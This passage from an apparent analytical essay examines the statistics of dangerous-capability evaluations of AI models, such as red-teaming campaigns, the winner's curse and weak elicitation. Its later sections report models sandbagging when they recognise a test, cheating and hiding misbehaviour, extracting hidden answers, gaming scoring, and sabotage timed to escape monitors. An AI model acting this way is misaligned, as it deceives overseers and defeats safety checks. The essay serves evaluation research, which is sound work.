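The evaluator can clear the model only if the upper bound for every configuration is below the score threshold. This requires no correction for multiple tests, just as none is needed when a model must pass tests of ten different capabilities. Hait traces the argument to the intersection-union principle, a classical result.

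The argument works even if the evaluator invents new prompts in response to earlier results. The first dangerous configuration that the search reaches has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, because its attempts are new regardless of what led the evaluator to it. This holds only if the evaluator gives each configuration its full planned number of attempts (or uses a confidence sequence) and reports every configuration.

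A test that flags configurations needs a correction when it is applied to many of them. If 20 configurations all have a true rate of exactly 10 percent and each gets 100 attempts, there is a 56 percent chance that at least one reaches the usual cut-off of 16 successes. The Bonferroni correction raises the cut-off to 20 and brings the chance of any false flag below 5 percent. It also lowers the chance of flagging a configuration with a true rate of 20 percent, from 87 percent to 54 percent.

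Neither test covers configurations that nobody tried, so the best possible rate could be higher than the upper bound on the best rate found.

An evaluator who screens configurations briefly and runs the full test only on the best performer, to avoid testing them all thoroughly, can easily miss a dangerous one. Suppose one configuration has a true success rate of 15 percent and 19 others have a rate of 5 percent. The evaluator tries each one 10 times, picks the one with the most successes (at random if there is a tie) and gives it 100 new attempts. The dangerous configuration is selected only 29 percent of the time. Otherwise the evaluator tests one with a rate of 5 percent, which passes the clearing test 44 percent of the time. The overall chance of a false clearance is about 31 percent. The final interval is valid for the selected configuration, but it gives no upper bound for the others.

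### The winner's curse

An evaluator who skips the new attempts and reports the highest original score will tend to overstate the success rate. If 20 configurations all have a true success rate of 5 percent and each gets 100 attempts, the highest observed rate averages 9.4 percent. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Part of the highest score is due to luck, so new attempts with the same configuration would succeed about 5 percent of the time.

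The winner's curse exaggerates the danger of a capability, which leads to false alarms, but it makes safeguards look more effective than they are. Suppose a developer tries 20 filters, all of which leave the rate of harmful answers at exactly 10 percent, and reports the one with the fewest harmful answers in 100 attempts. That filter passes the ordinary clearing test 38 percent of the time. The developer needs only one of the 20 to pass, so the argument against a correction doesn't apply.

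Scoring a chosen prompt on new attempts removes the advantage it got from lucky results, because the results used to choose it no longer count towards its score. The new attempts should also use new tasks, because a prompt refined on 20 tasks may contain hints that fit those 20. Repeating them would measure how well the prompt works on the tasks it was refined on.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied the curse in automated prompt search. They ran two search methods at four budgets on 11 open-weight models, using maths and law questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. Each search used 100 questions and left a shortlist of six or ten configurations. More than 1,000 separate questions were available for the final evaluation. Their method, SIREN, works in four steps:

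1. Freeze the shortlist so that no new configurations can enter.
2. Split the evaluation questions in half at random. Use one half to give each configuration a weight, with more weight for higher scores.
3. Use the other half to measure the weighted average score.
4. Repeat with ten different splits, average the results and calculate an interval that allows for both the choice of weights and the measurement.

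Reporting the highest score on all the evaluation questions overstated the reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points across the four combinations of subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. Using SIREN also led to the correct conclusion about whether searching had improved on the default prompt in 167 of 176 comparisons, compared with 109 using the highest score.

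These figures overstate the curse. The reference value is the true score of SIREN's own weighted rule, so part of the gap comes from comparing the best configuration with an average of several. By the paper's formula, a configuration that scores 40 percent gets about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30 percent, so the rule is close to a plain average of the shortlist. When Zhang and colleagues judged each method against its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both methods got 165 of 176 comparisons right. With over 1,000 questions and at most ten candidates, luck adds little to the highest score. The curse is much stronger with 100 attempts and 20 candidates, as in the example above.

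SIREN also doesn't measure what a dangerous-capability evaluator needs to know. An average over the shortlist is relevant to a developer who might deploy any configuration on it, but an attacker would pick the most effective one. The method's guarantee applies only after the shortlist is frozen, so it doesn't cover an open-ended search that keeps generating candidates. Its practice of separating the choice of configurations from their measurement is still worth copying.

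### Expert red-teaming

A human expert trying to make a model do something dangerous runs the most adaptive kind of search. The expert chooses each probe based on the model's earlier replies, changes tactics when something looks promising, and usually stops at the first success or when time runs out.

Suppose an expert sends 100 probes and all of them fail. If the probes were independent attempts, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3 percent. But they share the expert's ideas and skills, so they are likely to fail together if the expert has misjudged the model. The bound would apply, at most, to the kind of probe the expert sent. A success doesn't give a meaningful rate per probe either. If the hundredth probe works and the expert stops, the observed success rate is 1 percent, even though the expert may now be able to repeat the attack at will.

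Counting the whole campaign as one trial, as Kaur does, avoids both problems. The target quantity is the share of campaigns that would succeed, given similar experts, tools and time. If every campaign fails, the 95 percent upper bound on that share falls slowly:

| Independent campaigns, all failed | Upper bound on the share that would succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |

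On its own, a single failed campaign is compatible with a model that 19 out of 20 such campaigns would break. It can be stronger evidence if the evaluator knows from a positive control how often such campaigns succeed against a dangerous model.

A campaign counts as a separate trial only if it starts from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Two experts who swap notes each evening are running one campaign. Sharing notes may well be the best way to find an attack, so an evaluator has to choose between the most effective search and the one that is easiest to analyse statistically. The choice matters less when the search finds an attack, because a confirmed success is just as strong as proof if the search was adaptive.

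### Rebuilt task suites

Evaluators also choose tasks based on results over months and years. Once models solve nearly every task in a suite, their scores are too similar to distinguish them, so evaluators replace the solved tasks with harder ones. This is the up-and-down rule on a larger scale, and it affects scores in the same way.

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 tasks. The evaluator replaces 80 of the solved tasks with harder ones, on which the model succeeds 10 percent of the time. The model's expected score on the new suite is 18 percent, so it goes from well above a 50 percent score threshold to well below it. A score of 50 percent no longer represents the capability threshold it was chosen to represent.

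Scoring a model with the same results used to choose the tasks is worse. For example, a model might have a 50 percent chance of solving each of 1,000 candidate tasks. An evaluator runs it once on each task and builds a suite from the roughly 500 it fails. Its recorded score on the suite is zero, and the usual formula gives an upper bound of 0.6 percent on its success rate, but it would solve about half the tasks on a new attempt. Evaluators need to rerun the model used for filtering on the suite before comparing it with a newer one.

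Item-response models offer a way to carry a threshold over to a new suite. Li and colleagues divided large benchmarks into parts, estimated difficulties separately in each part and then put the parts on one scale, using the fact that the same models had answered all of them. An evaluator could do the same by running several models on both the old suite and the new one. Ability estimates from the new suite become old-scale values through a straight line,

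$$\theta_{\text{old}}=A\,\theta_{\text{new}}+B,$$

where $A$ and $B$ make the average and the spread of the shared models' abilities agree. If two models score 1 and 3 on the old scale and −1 and 0 on the new one, then $A=2$ and $B=3$. A threshold at 6 on the old scale becomes 1.5 on the new one.

That threshold is above both models, so its position depends on the assumption that the line stays straight where there is no data. This will often happen, because a dangerous level of ability is usually one that earlier models haven't reached. The shared models also need to pass some tasks and fail others in each suite, but older models tend to fail all the new tasks and newer models tend to solve all the old ones. Li and colleagues had an easier job because they were linking parts of the same benchmark and had thousands of shared models. When too few models can link the suites, the evaluator has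 to go back to the capability threshold, ask experts what score on the new tasks would represent it, and fix that score before testing the next model.

### Which adaptive choices leave a valid confidence set?

In an adaptive evaluation, the statistical tests used to construct a confidence set must also be valid under the rule that chose the tasks. The table shows how this requirement applies to the practices above.

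| What the results decide | Analysis | What a confidence set can validly cover |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the next task | Pooled count | Nothing about ability |
| Difficulty of the next task | Confidence sequence for each level | Success rate at that level, if tasks there are random draws |
| Difficulty of the next task | Item-response model | Ability, if the model and difficulties are right |
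| Next draw from a fixed pool | Weighted scores | Pool average, if every task had a known, positive probability |
| Next configuration to try | Upper bounds for all of them | Best rate among those tried, as an upper bound |
| Configuration to report | Attempts used to choose it | Nothing, without a correction for the choice |
| Configuration to report | New attempts at new tasks | Success rate of that configuration |
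| Next probe in a campaign | Count of probes | Nothing about the model's general vulnerability |
| Next probe in a campaign | Count of independent campaigns | Share of similar campaigns that would succeed |
| Tasks kept in a suite | Results used to choose them | Nothing about the new suite |
| Tasks kept in a suite | New attempts | Success rate on the new suite, which needs its own score threshold |

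## What do both forms of verdict miss?

Even a valid confidence set, like the matching pass/fail verdict, describes a model's success rate only under the prompts, tools, scoring rules and budget the evaluator used. Someone deciding whether to release the model needs to know what it could do under other conditions, such as in the hands of a patient attacker with better tools.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list assumptions behind the claim that a model is safe because it failed dangerous-capability tests. The evaluator must have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, the test tasks must be a good measure of the dangerous ones, and the testing must have brought out the model's full ability. They argue that if a developer can't justify these assumptions, the results support no conclusion beyond the specific tests.

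### Weak elicitation

Here, the attainable rate means the highest success rate that a model's likely users could reach. Evaluators often measure a lower rate because they have less time. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days, while an attacker might work with a model for months. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) claimed that its model was weak at deception on complex tasks, but added that it was not highly confident in its elicitation of the abilities it had tested.

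For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify assuming that elicitation was adequate, because they can give evaluators more than attackers will have, such as fine-tuning and a version of the model without safety training. This assumption is harder to justify for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, because the evaluator then has to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and nobody knows how to confirm that.

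An evaluator can still carry this unknown into the confidence set. Let $p$ be the success rate under test conditions and $r$ the attainable rate, and suppose that testing brings out at least a fraction $f$ of the attainable rate, so $p\ge f\,r$. If $U$ is an upper bound for $p$, then

$$r\le\frac{p}{f}\le\frac{U}{f}.$$

The widened bound $U/f$ has the same coverage as $U$, provided that $f$ doesn't overstate the fraction of the attainable rate that testing brings out. After 100 failures in 100 attempts, $U$ is 3 percent. If testing brings out at least half of the attainable rate, the bound becomes 6 percent, so the model still passes at a 10 percent threshold. If testing brings out only a quarter, the bound is 12 percent and the model doesn't pass.

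| Successes in 100 attempts | Upper bound $U$ | Bound if $f$ is one half | Bound if $f$ is one quarter | Smallest $f$ that clears the model at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 6% | 12% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 9% | 19% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 12% | 25% | 0.62 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 18% | 36% | 0.89 |

The last column may be the most useful to publish, because it lets readers who disagree about $f$ see whether their disagreement affects the verdict.

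The lower end of an interval doesn't need widening, because the attainable rate can't be below the rate the evaluator reached. After 7 successes, the interval from 3.3 to 12.7 percent becomes 3.3 to about 25 percent if $f$ is one half. So a flagging test remains valid under weak elicitation, but a clearing test may not.

More attempts narrow only part of this interval. If the model's measured rate really is 7 percent and $f$ could be anywhere from one half to 1, unlimited testing still leaves the attainable rate somewhere between 7 and 14 percent. Narrowing it further takes better elicitation or better evidence about $f$. A model might also never succeed without a certain tool but often succeed with it. If the evaluator doesn't supply that tool, $f$ is zero and the results give no upper bound on the attainable rate.

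### Safety margins

Developers more often deal with weak elicitation by adding a safety margin to the score threshold. Lowering the threshold from 10 to 5 percent gives the same verdicts as assuming that $f$ is one half, since $U$ is below 5 percent exactly when $2U$ is below 10 percent.

The margin is harder for outsiders to see, though. A reader who finds a threshold of 5 percent in a report can't tell whether that is the dangerous level or half of it, or what the margin is meant to cover. If a developer expects elicitation to miss half of the attainable rate and later tools to double that rate, it needs a threshold at a quarter of the dangerous level. A threshold at half that level would cover only one of the two.

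One advantage of a margin is that the developer usually fixes it before testing. A developer that can choose $f$ after seeing the results could pick a value that clears the model, so it should register $f$ in advance along with the threshold.

### Reference models

An evaluator can estimate $f$ with a reference model already known to have the capability. This might be a model that the developer has fine-tuned on similar tasks, or an older one whose limits testers have explored for a long time. A separate team tests the model by the usual procedure without knowing how capable it is.

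Suppose the reference model is known to reach a 60 percent success rate, and the team gets 30 successes in 100 attempts. The natural estimate of $f$ is one half, but 30 successes might be lucky. To allow for that, the evaluator can divide the tolerated 5 percent error equally between the two evaluations. With a 2.5 percent error, the lower bound on the team's success rate is 21.2 percent, so $f$ is at least $21.2/60$, or 0.354. With the same error, the upper bound for a new model that failed all 100 attempts is 3.6 percent, and

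$$\frac{3.6\%}{0.354}\approx 10.2\%.$$

The natural estimate gave a bound of 6 percent, but this one doesn't clear the model at a 10 percent threshold.

The larger difficulty is that $f$ may differ between the reference model and the new one. Testers may know which prompts and tools suit an older model but not which suit its successor. An ability that developers add by fine-tuning may also be easier to elicit than one that emerged in ordinary training. Testing on a reference model is therefore better for showing that a procedure is weak than for showing that it is strong. If the team can't elicit an ability the reference model is known to have, its failure to elicit an ability from another model is little evidence that the ability is absent.

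### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that they are in an evaluation. This doesn't affect a capability score if the model tries as hard as it otherwise would, but the score will be too low if the model deliberately underperforms. If a model holds back in a share $s$ of its attempts and otherwise performs at the attainable rate, then $f=1-s$. A model that holds back in half its attempts therefore succeeds at half the attainable rate. One that always holds back fails every attempt, so its results look the same as those of a model that can't do the task.

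Google discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its report on Gemini 4 Argon, as part of assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also could not rule out that the model, without mitigations, is approaching the level Google tracks for stealth and situational awareness, which indicates the potential to undermine or evade human oversight. In a review of the report, thezvi finds Argon's evaluation awareness much higher than before and sees mixed evidence on how much it affects the results.

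OpenAI reports a similar trend. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the company's statement quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The newer model's scores on some biology tests also fell slightly. Thezvi worries that this may reflect underperformance, but chance could explain a slight fall equally well. A confidence interval for the new score can't distinguish between these explanations, because it covers only the rate the model displayed.

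When Anthropic discussed in 2025 whether deception could have distorted its findings, one point it raised was its model's limited ability to reason subtly about evaluation. A developer with a model like Argon or Astra would find that point harder to make. Whether a model recognizes a test also matters when testing safeguards. Astra never attacked the systems around a test in OpenAI's simulations, but that is good evidence about ordinary use only if Astra behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

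When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it was somewhat reassured by how open the model's misbehaviour was. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly overtly, and OpenAI noticed and shared the incidents, which suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less of this behaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot settle whether a model has learned this, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

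### How to count cheating

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating also caused a scoring problem. When METR tried to measure the model's 50 percent time horizon, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task didn't allow, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same attempts.

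| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and describes the highest as nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The interval calculated with METR's usual scoring rule contains neither of the other two estimates. It accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from luck, but not from the choice of scoring rule.

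The right way to score cheating depends on the decision. An employer who wants honest work would count it as failure, though a model that cheated might have solved the task properly if it had tried. Someone assessing cyber risk might count it as success, since getting round a system's restrictions is arguably the dangerous skill. But a model that finds a hidden answer hasn't shown that it could produce one. Discarding attempts that involved cheating could make the remaining results too favourable, since models may cheat mostly on tasks they can't otherwise solve. It also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

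An evaluator who can't decide between the first two rules could report every horizon that either interval contains. If both intervals are valid, this wider set has at least 95 percent coverage whichever rule is right. But it runs from 5 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, which is too wide to help anyone make a decision.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That is probably the best available judgement, but a trend is weak evidence that a particular model follows it, and one reason to test models is to find any that don't.

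Scoring rules affect some models much more than others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a startup that ran models through 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring 0.8 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8 percent of the time. Those rates won't carry over directly to other tests if, as METR believes, prompts and the exact wording of instructions influence how often a model cheats. But if the differences are similarly large elsewhere, changing the scoring rule could change how models rank.

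### From test tasks to real harm

A model can also do badly at a test task and still be dangerous, or do well and be harmless. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, gives the example of misleading people. This is easy with a trusting novice and may be very hard with an expert, and it isn't clear which is closer to a real attack. He also asks whether evaluations measure the hard part of an attack, which might be waiting for the right moment or staying consistent over a long time.

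METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of differences: software can score every task automatically, no other agents are involved, and few tasks punish mistakes or require the model to use a limited resource sparingly. Lee adds that the goals of real work may change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well.

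These differences mostly make tests easier than reality. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in those companies' own research than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted study, also from November 2026, in which METR claimed that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Anthropic's own threshold is a sustained twofold speed-up, so the disagreement about how well benchmarks carry over to real work directly affects safeguards.

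If a real attack is harder than the test, an upper bound on a model's success at the test is also an upper bound on its success at the attack. A test used to clear models is then cautious, while one used to flag them raises too many alarms. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that this holds only if a model must be able to succeed at the test task to cause the harm. A model that can't write an attack on a browser might get into the same network by tricking an employee, and failing the browser test doesn't rule that out. They think evaluators might be able to justify the assumption for human attackers if the evaluators understand the possible routes as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for a model acting alone, which could find routes that no human would consider.

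Real use also gives a model far more opportunities than a test does. Duvenaud and his colleagues at Anthropic gathered statistics on single interactions, projected them onto the hundreds of thousands of interactions in a year of deployment, and worked backwards to a threshold. Suppose a model has 200,000 independent opportunities for sabotage and the developer accepts at most a 5 percent chance of any success. The success rate per opportunity must then be below about 1 in 4 million. Showing this directly would take almost 12 million failed attempts in a row.

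Monitoring can make the threshold testable. Suppose each attempt at sabotage has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a separate 20 percent chance of detection, and the developer withdraws the model at the first detection. The chance that a success comes first is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.20}\approx 4.8\%,$$

however many opportunities the model has. An evaluator can estimate both rates from a few hundred attempts. Two of the tests that Duvenaud presented do include an overseer who looks for suspicious behaviour. The calculation fails, however, if the model waits for an occasion when the overseer is unlikely to notice.

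### Inability arguments

All four gaps weaken the inability argument, that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* shows how to set one out for cyber risk, in three steps:

1. Divide the risk into specific cases, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and concentrate on the easiest. A model that can't manage the easiest harmful actions is very unlikely to manage harder ones.
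2. Choose test tasks to stand for each case, and justify the choice with expert opinion or experiments.
3. Choose evaluations for those tasks and explain why they are sufficient, including what the evaluator did about weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance.

The institute considers this a good argument for models with low enough capabilities. It is less confident near the thresholds, where doubts about the tasks, the thresholds and possible underperformance matter more. The table of widened bounds shows the effect for elicitation alone. With no successes in 100 attempts, the model stays below the 10 percent threshold even if testing brought out only 30 percent of its attainable success rate. With 4 successes, the model still passes the ordinary test, but it stays below the threshold after widening only if testing brought out at least 89 percent of that rate, an assumption few evaluators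 could defend.

For more capable models, the AI Security Institute expects developers to argue from safeguards as well. Such arguments usually still include the claim that the model is unable to do something, such as cause harm intentionally.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to go further and require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, submit them to outside experts for review, and stop development if the justifications are inadequate. They worry that evaluations could otherwise give a false sense of security. But they acknowledge that developers can't currently justify several of the assumptions for models that might act autonomously. The rule could therefore halt work on safe models. A regulator less worried about autonomous models could require the published list of assumptions without the automatic halt.

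### Ranking and early warning

Barnett and Thiergart still think developers should run evaluations whose assumptions they can't justify, because the results are informative. One use is to rank models. If testing brings out the same fraction $f$ of every model's attainable rate, the measured rates are all too low but in the right order. If $f$ differs between models, the order can be wrong. A model with an attainable rate of 20 percent and an $f$ of one quarter scores 5 percent, while a model with an attainable rate of 8 percent and an $f$ of three quarters scores 6 percent. This error can occur when comparing an older model with one that recognises tests more often.

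Another use is early warning. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat tests as giving a lower bound on how dangerous a model is. They put danger on a single scale and assume that tests can miss an ability but never report one that isn't there. In the simplest version, the tests have the same sensitivity $k$ everywhere on the scale. If a model's true level is $y$ and the threshold is $y^*$, the chance that the tests detect the crossing is

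$$1-e^{-k(y-y^*)}.$$

Let one unit be the typical increase in danger from one model generation to the next. With $k=1$, the tests have a 63 percent chance of detecting a model one generation past the threshold, rising to 95 percent at three generations. With $k=3$, the chance is already 95 percent at one generation. Insensitive tests therefore still give a warning, but it comes late. Whether it comes too late depends on how much harm a model could do in the meantime.

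This assumes that the tests don't get worse as models improve. The warning may never come if more dangerous models are also better at underperforming, since $k$ then falls as danger rises, or if evaluators have no tests above the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between two kinds of test. Tests near the level current models have reached track steady progress, while tests for much more severe dangers limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed. The researchers add that competition between developers can undermine even good tests by reducing investment in them or discouraging companies from acting on the results.
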